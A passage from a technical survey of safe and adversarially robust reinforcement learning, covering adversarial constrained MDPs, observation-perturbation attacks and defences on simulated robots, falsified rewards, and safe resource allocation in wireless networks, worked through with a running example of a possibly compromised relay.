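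Ganguly and colleagues prove that after $T$ episodes both the regret and the total violation are at most on the order of

$$\beta_T^H\, C^H H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$$

times factors that depend on how sharply the reward and safety score can change. Here $\beta_T$ scales the margin of error, $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and $C$ grows with how sensitively the next state and the two policies respond to small changes. If $\beta_T^H\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, the paper concludes that the average regret and the average violation both shrink to zero. The factor $(\beta_T C)^H$ is a serious weakness for long episodes, since even a base of 2 multiplies the bound by about $10^{30}$ over 100 steps.

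The regret guarantee compares worst-case rewards, but the violation guarantee counts only breaches against the opponent the algorithm actually played. A safe episode against that opponent therefore doesn't prove that the policy is safe against every opponent. The algorithm partly makes up for this by choosing an opponent that looks as harmful as possible under the current model.

RHC-UCRL chooses the opponent's policy and records the opponent's action at every step. This is possible in a simulator or a planned security exercise. A transmitter connected to a hidden relay can't choose the relay's policy or record its actions, so it could use RHC-UCRL to prepare for attacks but not to learn about a real opponent during operation.

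The experiments used two standard control tasks in which an opponent disturbed the movement. When balancing a pole on a cart, RHC-UCRL kept the cost below the limit of 30 and approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes. Its predecessor, RH-UCRL, which has no safety limit, broke the limit persistently after about 1,000 episodes. When swinging a pendulum upright, RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit but received less reward than RH-UCRL. The paper tested no method that has a safety limit but doesn't model the opponent, so the results don't show how much of the safety comes from modelling the opponent rather than from having a limit.

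### When only the losses are hostile

Research on CMDPs also uses "adversarial" for a weaker opponent that can change the losses between episodes but not the transitions. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) covers an opponent that picks a loss function before each episode, while the costs that count towards the limit come from a fixed distribution. The losses, costs and transitions are linear functions of known features, which keeps the computation manageable when there are many states. Over $K$ episodes, regret and constraint violation grow no faster than $K^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

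Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, let the opponent change the costs as well and still reduce both rates to $\sqrt K$. Ignoring constants, this lowers the total over 10,000 episodes from 1,000 to 100. Their algorithm doesn't need Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly within the limits. A second version achieves the same rate even when episodes within the limits cannot offset violations in other episodes.

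Both papers assume that the agent learns the whole loss function for each episode, including the losses of actions it didn't take. When a transmitter sends a frame over its own link, it would therefore have to find out whether the relay would have attacked in that frame, which a hidden relay doesn't reveal.

The benchmark also differs from a maximin guarantee. Regret here compares the agent with the best fixed policy for the sequence of losses that actually occurred. Suppose a relay attacks only when the agent has come to rely on it. While the agent stays away, the relay doesn't attack, so those frames count as missed gains in the regret. The comparison leaves out the attacks that the agent would have provoked by using the relay in those frames.

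### If the opponent can do more than expected

All these methods fix in advance what the opponent can do.

| Method | What the opponent can do | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The κ update | Take control at each step with probability κ | κ and the cost of the worst move |
| Adversarial driving | Control one step in eleven | An opponent to train against |
| Hidden Byzantine attacks | Replace the actions of a fixed, unknown set of members | The planned actions, true states and true rewards |
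| RHC-UCRL | Follow any policy in a given set | Control of the opponent in training |
| Adversarial-loss CMDPs | Change losses, and in one case costs, between episodes | The full loss function after each episode |

Underestimating the attack rate can lose the agent much more than overestimating it. Suppose the designer assumes a 5% attack rate, so the agent uses the relay. If the true rate is 10%, the agent loses 1 unit per frame compared with using its own link. If the opponent can attack in every frame, the agent loses 46. If the designer instead assumes the worst and the agent uses its own link, it loses only 1.5 units per frame compared with the relay when the true rate is 5%. A designer who must commit to one route, and who thinks the rate is either 5% or 100%, should choose the agent's own link if the probability of 100% is above about 3.2%.

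*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) aims to make training less sensitive to a badly chosen range of opponents. It trains several opponents and maximises the agent's average return against the worst $k$ of them. If all opponents count equally, this objective is CVaR over opponents. Suppose ten opponents attack the relay at rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. The relay averages 5.5 against the worst three, so the agent uses its own link, but with the worst six the average rises to 6.25 and the agent uses the relay. Neither setting prepares the agent for an opponent that attacks in half of all frames, because the range stops at 10%.

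An agent can also check the assumption against its own record of attacks. If the attack rate is 5%, the chance of three or more attacks in ten frames is about 1.2%, so seeing that many is good evidence of a higher rate. By then the agent has lost at least 110 units compared with using its own link. The agent also can't use this check to detect an opponent that is waiting to make its first attack.

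Sun and Wang assume the least, since their learner doesn't need to know which members the opponent controls or how often they act. But the set of compromised members must stay the same, and the states and rewards the learner sees must be true. A relay that confirms delivery of frames it has destroyed violates the second condition.

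## When a hostile part falsifies what the agent observes

A mean, a tail average, a running total of costs and a belief are all calculated from recorded data. If the relay supplies the records, whoever controls it can choose the results. Suppose a compromised relay destroys half of the frames it receives and reports every frame as delivered. After 20 frames, an agent that trusts the reports calculates the figures in the middle column.

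| Quantity | From the relay's reports | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yield per frame | 10 | −15 |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | −40 |
| Attack rate, to compare with a 1% limit | 0% | 50% |
| Highest attack rate in the credal set | 9% | 50% |
| Belief that the relay is compromised | one in nine million | 100% |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, and more data only makes the errors worse. After 237 such reports, even the credal agent that ranks frames by CVaR accepts the relay.

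The agent's false confidence disappears if its observation model allows for false reports. Under that model, a sound relay and a compromised one always report a delivery, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 10% however many reports arrive. The agent learns nothing from the reports, but they don't mislead it either. They also can't mislead the strict shield or the agent that plans for an attack in every frame, because both stay on their own link and never use the reports.

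### Observations that are wrong by a limited amount

Most research on false observations uses the state-perturbation model. The environment is in state $s$, but the agent receives $\tilde s = \nu(s)$, where an adversary chooses $\nu$ subject to

$$\|\tilde s - s\|_p \le \epsilon$$

With the maximum norm, the usual choice in experiments, each number in the observation may be off by at most $\epsilon$. The agent picks its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)$, but the reward, the cost and the next state depend on the true $s$. The opponent in the previous section changes the dynamics instead of the observation.

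The model suits readings on a scale, such as speed, position or signal strength, but is of little use for delivery reports. If 1 means "delivered" and 0 means "lost", an $\epsilon$ below 1 cannot flip the report, and an $\epsilon$ of 1 makes it worthless. The results below therefore apply to a transmitter that chooses its route by a reading such as the relay's load, but not to one that relies on the relay's delivery reports.

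### Why a policy at its limit is easy to push over

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied this model to CMDPs in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit, so every tempting policy breaks the limit.

If tempting policies exist and the agent can randomise between policies, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. If its expected cost were lower, the agent could get more reward by following a tempting policy in a small share of episodes without exceeding the limit. In the relay example with a limit of 1% attacked frames, the best policy sends exactly 20% of frames through the relay, so any false reading that raises this share breaks the limit.

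An attack that raises the reward is therefore dangerous. An agent acting on false observations still follows some policy, and if that policy earns more than the best permitted one, it must break the limit. For example, if false readings lead the transmitter to use the relay in every frame, the mean yield rises from 6.3 to 7.5, which looks like an improvement to an operator who watches only the yield, but the attack rate also rises from 1% to 5%.

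Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, drone and four-legged robot. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The standard agents used PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. Adversarial training added false observations to the training episodes, so that the penalty responded to violations under attack, and increased $\epsilon$ gradually. The adversarially trained agents in the table were trained against an attack that raises cost and tested against one that raises reward.

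| Task | Clean reward, standard | Clean reward, adversarial training | Cost under attack, standard | Cost under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 506 | 184 | 0.02 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 263 | 79 | 13 |
| Four-legged robot, Run | 703 | 615 | 121 | 5.3 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 270 | 89 | 9.0 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 310 | 20 | 11 |
| Four-legged robot, Circle | 187 | 122 | 81 | 9.0 |

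Without an attack, no standard agent had a cost above 5. In four of the six tasks, the standard agent's reward rose under the attack, which made the attack hard to notice. In the Circle task, the car's reward fell by 34% and the drone's by 83%, so the attack did not work as the theory assumes. An older attack, which changes the agent's actions as much as possible, often lowered the reward without raising the cost much, probably because it kept the robots away from the risky areas.

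Adversarial training removed most of the added cost but reduced the clean reward by between 10% and 56%. In principle it also gives a guarantee, because a policy that stays within the limit under the worst cost-raising attack does so under every perturbation of the same size. The experiments could only approximate that worst attack, and in the drone's Run task another attack was worse. The adversarially trained agent had a cost of 13 under the reward-raising attack and 3 under the cost-raising one.

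For a single false observation in state $s$, the paper bounds the increase in expected cost by

$$2L\epsilon\,C_m\Big(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $L$ measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $C_m$ is the highest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. A designer can reduce the bound by making the policy less sensitive to the observation or by keeping the agent further from danger. The corresponding bound for a whole episode is too loose to certify much. At a discount factor of 0.99, it exceeds the highest possible cost once a false observation can shift the action probabilities by about a quarter of a percentage point.

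### A worst-case cost without a training opponent

Training against one attack may leave an agent open to others. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, instead estimate the highest cost that any false observation within the bound could cause. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions the policy might choose if its observation were anywhere within $\epsilon$ of $s$. The worst-case cost then satisfies

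$$Q_c^{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_c^{\text{wc}}(s',a')\Big]$$

The algorithm finds $\Omega$ with convex relaxation, a technique that computes outer bounds on a neural network's output over a range of inputs. It then applies the cost limit to the worst-case estimate. The published formula for the training target has a minimum where this definition has a maximum, presumably a misprint, because a minimum would estimate the best case.

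TCRL is designed for perturbations that are correlated over time, meaning that the error can change only by a limited amount from one step to the next. Gradual drift in a reading is harder to spot than a sudden jump. In theory, however, this limit restricts the opponent, and the maximum above already covers every sequence of errors that stays within $\epsilon$ at each step. The estimate is therefore just as relevant to uncorrelated errors.

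A second part of the method is meant to stop an attacker from predicting the agent's rewards. It limits how strongly rewards under attack correlate over a time window and how fast the entropy of their distribution changes. The table shows costs for two simulated robots.

| Task | Correlated attack: standard | Correlated attack: adversarial training | Correlated attack: TCRL | Cost-raising attack: adversarial training | Cost-raising attack: TCRL |
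|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 75 | 25 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball, Run | 242 | 29 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car, Run | 31 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Compared with adversarial training, TCRL helped the ball much more than the car, which hardly benefited. Xu and colleagues report that TCRL reduced cost by a factor of up to 190, but that figure comes from the car's Run task and compares TCRL with an agent trained on random noise. Against the cost-raising attack, adversarially trained agents did better than TCRL in all four tasks, but they had been trained against that attack. Without an attack, TCRL's reward was 7% to 17% below the standard agent's.

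The safety gain comes mainly from the worst-case estimate. Without it, the cost under the correlated attack rose to between 4.8 and 28. Without the limits on rewards, the agent received 8% to 29% less reward under attack, but its cost fell to zero in two tasks and stayed below 3 in the others.

### Policies that react less to small changes

Regularisation is a cheaper defence. It adds a penalty to the training objective for how much the agent's behaviour changes when its observation moves within the bound. If $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy's behaviour under the worst false observations, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

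$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{TV}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{wc}})\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute value. The distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. If a false reading changes the transmitter's use of the relay from 20% to 25%, the distance is 0.05.

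Two other methods started from different ideas. Radial trains on the loss under worst-case behaviour, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose value stays high under attack. Andam and colleagues derive bounds for both methods, and the same distance appears in each bound, which explains why adding the penalty to either method had already helped in practice. On a simulated running robot, WocaR-RL alone scored 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the worst attack. With the penalty, it scored 4,786 without an attack and 4,397 under the worst one.

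Designers usually choose the weight of the penalty by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerance, such as a loss of at most 20% of the return under attack, and adjust the weight during training the way a CMDP method adjusts its Lagrange multiplier. They tested each method against 2,328 trained attackers per task. On a walking robot, the adjustable weight raised the return under the worst attack from 401 to 3,866, while the return without an attack fell from 6,129 to 5,763. On a hopping robot, the same change slightly lowered the return under attack and cut the return without an attack by more than a third.

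An agent can lose more than its tolerance. The best agent on the hopping robot had a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its score under the worst attack. This may be partly because the tolerance applies to the discounted return. The implementation also omits some terms of the bound and estimates the bound's constants from the available episodes.

These tests measure only the return, not safety costs. An agent may keep its return under attack by exceeding its safety limit, as in the 2022 experiments. There, the four-legged robot's safety cost in the Run task under the reward-raising attack was 123 with the ordinary penalty, no better than the standard agent's 121.

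### Conflicting evidence on defences for robots

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested defended policies that the 2022 team had released. Their attacker had no access to the controller's internals. The bound on the false observations was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone in 2022. The table shows the mean cost per episode.

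| Training | Car, Circle | Drone, Circle | Drone, Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial, reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Penalty on the largest change in behaviour | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty on changes under the cost-raising attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

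This reverses the 2022 ranking. Adversarial training gave little protection and made the drone less safe in the Run task, while the penalties reduced the cost in every case. But in that task, the penalties also lowered the drone's return without an attack from 1,137 to 553.

The larger bound may explain why adversarial training failed, because those policies had trained only on smaller errors, but it can't explain why the last penalty succeeded. In 2022 the same kind of penalty left the car with a cost of 91 in the Circle task under the cost-raising attack, even though the bound was half as large. Either the single policy that Fan and colleagues tested was unusually good, or their attack was weaker against this defence than the older attack was. A low cost under one attack therefore doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

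Staying well below the cost limit also worked. In the Run task, cars trained by another algorithm to drive more slowly earned 7% to 15% less reward without an attack and had no cost at attack bounds up to 0.10. At a bound of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard car. This fits the 2022 theory that the danger comes from using up the whole cost allowance.

The total cost of an episode can also hide damage. As the bound rose from 0.01 to 0.20 in the drone's Circle task, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The cost per step nearly tripled, but the total cost fell at the larger bounds because the drone flew for fewer steps.

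### False observations in a team

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied teams in which only some members receive false observations. In one task, six agents jointly controlled simulated robot hands. When three of the agents received false observations, one algorithm's safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while its reward rose slightly, from 619 to 627. Another algorithm's safety cost rose from 66 to 130 with no loss of reward. The attacker in these tests knew the agents' policies and the full state, which is a strong assumption.

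The extra cost from one step of false observations has a proven upper bound that is proportional to $\epsilon$ and grows with the square of the number of affected agents. The measured costs grew more slowly as more agents were affected. For the first algorithm, they were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 with one, two and three affected agents, whereas growth with the square would have given about 75 with three. Agents whose own observations are true can offset some of the harm by changing their actions.

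Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a defence that compares the safety cost the system predicts with the cost it observes, and raises an alarm when cost climbs while reward looks normal. This could work in their setting because the attacker changes only what the agents see, so the recorded costs are true, but it would fail against an attacker who can also falsify the costs.

### Rewards that are false

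If the agent has finished learning, false observations do harm only while they last, apart from any damage already done. False rewards during learning do harm for longer, because they become part of the agent's estimates. Suppose a relay that destroys half its frames reports 1,000 of them as delivered, and from then on the agent sees the true results. An agent that averages its whole record still values the relay at 10 when the false reports stop. It takes about 191 more frames for the average to fall below 6, and each of them yields on average 21 units less than the agent's own link would. The total loss over those frames is about 4,000 units, or 4 for each false report.

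An agent that gives recent frames more weight recovers sooner. With a constant step size of 0.01, its estimate falls below 6 after about 18 frames on average. But the relay can also win back the agent's trust sooner, by delivering frames for a while or by pretending to.

The agent can allow for false rewards if it knows how common they may be. If at most a share $\delta$ of the reports hide an attack, the true attack rate is at most the reported rate plus $\delta$. This sum must then stay below the earlier thresholds of 8% for an agent that maximises the average and 0.8% for one that ranks frames by CVaR at 10%. If more than 0.8% of reports could be false, no record, however long or clean, would justify using the relay for the CVaR agent.

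An opponent can also make the transmitter's own link look worse than it is. If that link appears to yield 3 instead of 6, an agent that maximises the average will use the relay at attack rates of up to 14%. The link's records therefore need as much protection as the relay's.

### Measurements the opponent cannot influence

To measure deliveries without relying on the relay, the recipient can count the frames that arrive and send the count back over the transmitter's own link. If the count has to travel through the relay, a digital signature prevents the relay from changing it but not from dropping it, so the transmitter should treat a missing count as a loss.

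A separate monitoring device adds no protection if the same opponent controls it. Suppose the relay and the monitor each have a 10% chance of being compromised. If the two risks are independent, both are compromised with probability 1%. If one intruder controls either both or neither, that probability is 10%, the same as for the relay alone. Devices in different places can still be compromised together if they share software, an owner or a password.

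The measurement must also be independent of the suspect data. A program that learned to predict costs from the relay's reports will predict no losses, and the next false report will match its prediction. When predicted and observed costs are compared, at least one of them must therefore come from data the relay did not supply.

The relay must not be able to predict which frames the transmitter will check, or it can deliver those and destroy others. If the checks are secret and random, the transmitter's loss depends on how often it checks. Suppose a compromised relay destroys half its frames and the transmitter leaves as soon as a check reveals a destroyed frame. If the transmitter checks every frame, it sends two frames on average and ends up 42 units worse off than if it had used its own link. If it checks one frame in ten, it sends 20 frames on average and ends up 420 units worse off. Without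 any checks, it loses another 21 units per frame for as long as it relies on the reports.

Checks also use capacity. If each uses 1 unit, checking every frame reduces the advantage of a sound relay from 4 units to 3, while checking one in ten reduces it only to 3.9. If a hostile relay behaves normally at first, even perfect checks cannot expose it before its first attack.

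## Resource allocation in wireless networks

A wireless network divides scarce resources among its users many times a second. These resources are channels, transmission power, time slots, and the paths that data take across relays and base stations. A channel is a slice of the radio spectrum, and two nearby transmitters interfere with each other if they use the same one at the same time.

The highest rate of a link depends on its bandwidth $W$ and on the ratio of signal to noise and interference:

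$$C = W\log_2(1+\mathrm{SINR}), \qquad \mathrm{SINR} = \frac{\text{received signal power}}{\text{noise} + \text{interference}}$$

With a bandwidth of 2, the transmitter's own link in the relay example reaches its rate of 6 units at a signal-to-noise ratio of 7, and the relay reaches its 10 units at a ratio of 31. Doubling the power on the transmitter's own link raises its rate only to 7.8, and matching the relay would take 4.4 times the original power. Interference with 11% of the signal's power removes the relay's advantage by cutting its rate from 10 to 6.

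### What the allocator cannot see or trust

Much of a wireless network is hidden from the agent that allocates its resources. Signal strength changes as people and vehicles move, and urgent packets must be sent before the agent can measure it. Interference comes from transmitters the agent does not control, and part of the path may run through another operator's equipment. Some of these hidden parts may also be hostile. A jammer deliberately transmits noise, a compromised user can misreport its needs, and a compromised relay can discard traffic.

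In open radio access networks (O-RAN), the control software can also be compromised. O-RAN is a set of specifications that lets an operator build a cellular network from different suppliers' hardware and software. One of its controllers runs third-party applications, called xApps, which adjust the network on timescales from ten milliseconds to a second. An xApp may be a learning agent that allocates channels using measurements that other xApps can also access. If a compromised xApp alters those measurements, the agent acts on false observations even though every radio works correctly.

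Overestimating a link's capacity can do more harm than underestimating it. If a link supports 10 units and a false reading shows 6, the allocator sends 6 and wastes 40% of the capacity. If the link supports 6 and the reading shows 10, the allocator sends faster than the receiver can decode, and the whole frame fails. The allocator can guard against false high readings by always sending at 6, which raises average throughput if more than 40% of the high readings are false.

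### One allocation problem in full

*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formulates wireless allocation as a CMDP with limits on the total over time, such as an average energy budget, and limits at every step, such as a maximum power. Adding a risk measure and the outside relay gives a complete problem for a transmitter that can divide each frame between the relay and its own link.

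- State: $s_t = (h_t, e_t, b_t)$, the gain of the transmitter's own channel, the energy left in its battery, and its belief that the relay is compromised.
- Action: $a_t = (x_t, p_t)$, the share of the frame that goes through the relay, and the power on the own link.
- Reward: $r_t = (1-x_t)\,W\log_2(1 + h_t p_t/\sigma^2) + x_t Y_t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise and $Y_t$ is the relay's yield, either 10 or −40.
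- Cost: $c_t = x_t A_t$, where $A_t$ is 1 if an attack strikes and 0 otherwise.
- Risk measure: CVaR of the return $G$ at level $\alpha$, with weight $w$.

The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d, \quad p_t \le P_{\max}, \quad e_t \ge E_{\min}$$

The first limit holds on average, and the other two hold in every frame.

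Suppose the own link always yields 6, an episode has 100 frames, and $d$ is 1, so attacks may hit at most one frame's worth of traffic per episode on average. This is the 1% limit from the earlier CMDP example, so the relay can again carry at most 20% of the traffic, with a mean yield of 6.3. Splitting each frame between the links makes an attack less damaging than sending whole frames over the relay at random, because an attacked frame yields −3.2 instead of −40.

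The table shows the return if the transmitter keeps the same share throughout the episode. The full-relay row breaks the limit and is included for comparison.

| Share of each frame on the relay | Mean | CVaR at 10%, independent attacks | CVaR at 10%, relay may be bad for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 20% | 630 | 589 | 180 |
| 100% | 750 | 545 | −1,500 |

If attacks are independent, using the relay up to the limit is best for weights $w$ below about 2.7. If instead there is a 5% chance that the relay attacks in all frames, this is best only for weights below 0.07. The limit on average cost allows the same relay use in both cases.

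### Protection against bad luck on the channel

Ultra-reliable low-latency communication is the class of 5G traffic for uses such as remote control and automated driving. Packets must arrive in less than a millisecond, with a success probability from 99.999% to 99.9999999%. A sender can improve its chances by transmitting copies of a packet over several channels at once. If each channel works with probability 90%, sending five copies raises the probability that at least one arrives to 99.999%, but those channels could have carried five different packets.

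*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for URLLC Traffic in Wireless Networks* (Ben-Khalifa, Assaad and Debbah, 2018) is an early learning approach to this trade-off. A controller divides a fixed number of channels among several users. The state is the time and each user's packet loss rate so far, the action is the number of channels given to each user, and the reward is the expected number of delivered packets. A state is a risk state if any user's loss rate exceeds a limit, and the episode ends there. The constraint caps the probability of ever reaching such a state.

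Ben-Khalifa and colleagues express the probability of reaching a risk state as an expected sum. They add a signal that is 1 on entering a risk state and 0 otherwise. Because the episode ends at the first 1, the signal's expected total equals that probability. They can then maximise $\xi r - \bar r$, where $r$ is the reward, $\bar r$ the risk signal and $\xi$ a weight, using value iteration when the channel statistics are known and Q-learning when they are not. This is equivalent to a fixed Lagrangian penalty of $1/\xi$ delivered packets for each visit to a risk state.

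The risk term makes the controller respond to past losses. The immediate reward depends only on how many channels each user gets, so by itself it gives the controller no incentive to help a user who has just lost several packets. But the definition of risk is strict at the start of an episode. With one packet per slot and a limit of 5%, a single loss in any of the first 19 slots pushes the average loss rate over the limit, while the same loss later may have little effect. Like any chance constraint, the cap also doesn't account for how far the loss rate exceeds its limit.

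CVaR takes the size of the excess into account. Gargari, Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning for Reliable mmWave Self-Backhauling*, apply it to networks in which only some base stations have a fibre connection. The others pass their traffic from station to station over millimetre-wave radio, which is fast but easily blocked. Each station without fibre runs a learning algorithm, Safehaul, that repeats these steps:

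1. Activate a link and record the estimated delay to a fibre station by that route.
2. Update the link's average delay and the CVaR of its delay, here the average over the longest delays.
3. Add the two figures, with a weight on CVaR.
4. Usually choose the link with the lowest sum next, but sometimes try a random link.

Suppose one route always takes 8 milliseconds, while another usually takes 5 but takes 25 one time in twenty. The second route has the lower average, 6 milliseconds, but its CVaR at 10% is 15. Safehaul would choose the steady route if the weight on CVaR exceeded 0.29, but only after it had encountered a long delay on the faster one. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 uses of the faster route include no long delay.

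Gargari and colleagues simulated networks in Manhattan and Padua, using ray tracing to model how radio signals bounce off buildings. Compared with two earlier algorithms, Safehaul reduced average latency by up to 43.2% and the variance of latency by up to 71.4%, and raised average throughput by up to 11.7%. The simulations suggest that giving more weight to the worst latencies need not worsen the average, because avoiding links that are sometimes very slow can improve both.

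Safehaul protects against blocked and congested links but assumes that neighbouring stations report truthfully. A station cannot observe a packet's whole journey, so it estimates the delay by adding the time at the next hop to the next station's estimate of the remaining delay. A compromised station could report a short remaining delay and attract traffic that it never delivers. CVaR calculated from such reports would not reveal the attack. When two stations need to send to the same receiver, the one that reports the longer queue and waiting time goes first, so a compromised station could also gain transmission time by exaggerating both.

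### Two safe-learning studies from 2026

Peng and colleagues used their formulation to control five simulated drones that serve as flying base stations. Each drone chooses its movements, channels and power. It sends data to the ground and broadcasts messages that help the others avoid it. The drones must stay at least 30 metres apart, and these messages must reach the other drones.

The learning algorithm is a form of Q-learning whose rewards include Lagrangian penalties and a penalty on the square of each violation. A separate flight controller acts as a shield. If a drone is about to come too close to another, the shield makes it hover and reduces its transmissions.

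*A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (Ibrahim and Nordin, 2026) simulates 30 devices that share four channels. In each time slot, an agent schedules which devices may transmit. The schedule is unsafe if any two of the chosen devices would interfere too strongly. Before the schedule is executed, a program checks it against a list of conflicting pairs. If the program finds a conflict, it keeps only a subset of devices that don't conflict. The agent also has a budget that shrinks with each correction. When the budget runs low, only one device may transmit.

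| Simulated task and method | Throughput | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, no limits | 65 Mbps | 19.99% |
| Drones, PPO with Lagrangian penalties | 65.37 Mbps | 10% |
| Drones, constrained Q-learning with shield | 50 Mbps | 0% |
| Scheduling, no limits | about 4,000 packets | frequent, no count |
| Scheduling, conflict check | 2,300–2,700 packets | 0 |
| Scheduling, conflict check and budget | about 1,000 packets | 0 |

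Avoiding every violation reduced the drones' throughput by 23%. The success rate of the collision-avoidance messages rose from 54% without limits to 100%, compared with 90% for the Lagrangian method. In Peng and colleagues' test results, the Lagrangian method's throughput was 15 Mbps higher than that of their own method, although they describe it as suboptimal by comparison. Its weakness was breaking the distance limit in 10% of cases.

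The shield, rather than learning, prevented collisions during training, since drones using the same algorithm without it crashed during exploration. The shield also helped the agents learn, as throughput settled at about 55 Mbps during training, compared with 48 Mbps without it. The shield relies on positions the drones broadcast over a separate channel, so it would fail if a compromised drone sent a false position.

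The communication guarantee was also limited to the conditions of training. Peng and colleagues reused the policies for larger groups without retraining:

| Drones | Throughput | Successful broadcasts | Attempts to break the distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.78 Mbps | 84% | 0 |
| 8 | 18.74 Mbps | 68% | 0 |
| 10 | 3.49 Mbps | 52% | 0.1% |

The agents had learned to keep their distance, but after a single drone was added, they no longer met the requirement that every message arrive. Peng and colleagues attribute the decline to physical limits, as the drones had only five channels to share. That explains the lost throughput, but it also means the safety messages depended on having enough spectrum.

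The convergence proof also assumes that any policy that meets a limit in total meets it in expectation at every step. Peng and colleagues admit that this looks stringent. The assumption fails for the earlier timetable that uses the relay in every fifth frame, which meets a 1% attack limit in total but not in each frame.

In a second simulation, a panel reflected radio signals around rubble to restore communication after a disaster. Ordinary Q-learning met the required signal quality in 81% of cases and used 6.75 watts. The constrained version met it in every case but used 9.96 watts, 47.5% more.

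In the scheduling study, most of the throughput loss came from the budget and had little to do with safety. The conflict check alone prevented every unsafe transmission, and adding the budget cut throughput by another 57% to 63%. The budget starts at 8 and each correction subtracts 4. A budget below 6 restricts the agent to one device, so a single correction triggers the restriction. The agent proposed an unsafe schedule in nearly every slot, so it spent almost the whole episode restricted.

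Ibrahim and Nordin claim "minimal performance degradation" in their abstract, which does not match a fall from 4,000 packets to 1,000, though they say that a looser budget would raise throughput without weakening the check. However, 4,000 is probably too high a baseline, because it counts four transmissions in each of 1,000 slots, and in their model a transmission with too much interference fails.

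### When other equipment follows unknown rules

In the Backpressure example from the first section, node 2's empty queue hid the packets stuck at node 3, so node 1 kept sending its traffic the wrong way. Liang and Modiano's Tracking-MaxWeight algorithm corrects this by keeping two sets of imaginary queues.

In each slot, the algorithm chooses routes for the nodes it controls and also guesses what the others will do. The first imaginary queue, $X_i$, is the queue that node $i$ would have if the guesses were right. The second, $Y_{ij}$, adds up how far the guesses about the link from $i$ to $j$ have exceeded the true traffic. The algorithm then favours links with a high weight

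$$W_{ij} = X_i - X_j - Y_{ij}$$

For a node that the operator controls, $Y$ is always zero and the rule resembles Backpressure with imaginary queues.

Suppose node 1 has sent 100 packets to node 2. The real queue at node 2 is empty, so Backpressure would keep sending packets there. Tracking-MaxWeight at first estimates that node 3 forwards the packets. Since node 3 never does, $Y_{34}$ grows and the weight of that link falls. The algorithm then stops counting packets as leaving node 3, and the imaginary backlog spreads back to node 2. Under the update rules, the 100 packets produce imaginary queues of roughly 40 packets at node 3 and 20 at node 2. These queues grow as more packets are sent that way, so node 1 eventually switches to the working route through node 5.

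Liang and Modiano prove that the algorithm keeps the network stable whenever any routing by the controllable nodes could do so. Stable means that queue lengths divided by elapsed time shrink to zero on average. The proof requires the other nodes to follow a fixed rule that ignores queue lengths, as many standard routing protocols do.

For nodes that do react to queues, Liang and Modiano use a reinforcement learning algorithm, TUCRL. It learns how the queues evolve and drops packets when queues grow too long, which keeps the number of states finite. They prove that the network remains stable and loses only a negligible fraction of packets, with a trade-off between throughput, delay and speed of learning.

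Tracking-MaxWeight does not need to know the other nodes' rules in advance, but after each slot it needs an accurate record of what they transmitted. If node 3 falsely reported that it had forwarded every packet, $Y_{34}$ would stay at zero and node 1 would keep using the broken route.

### Jammers and changing channels

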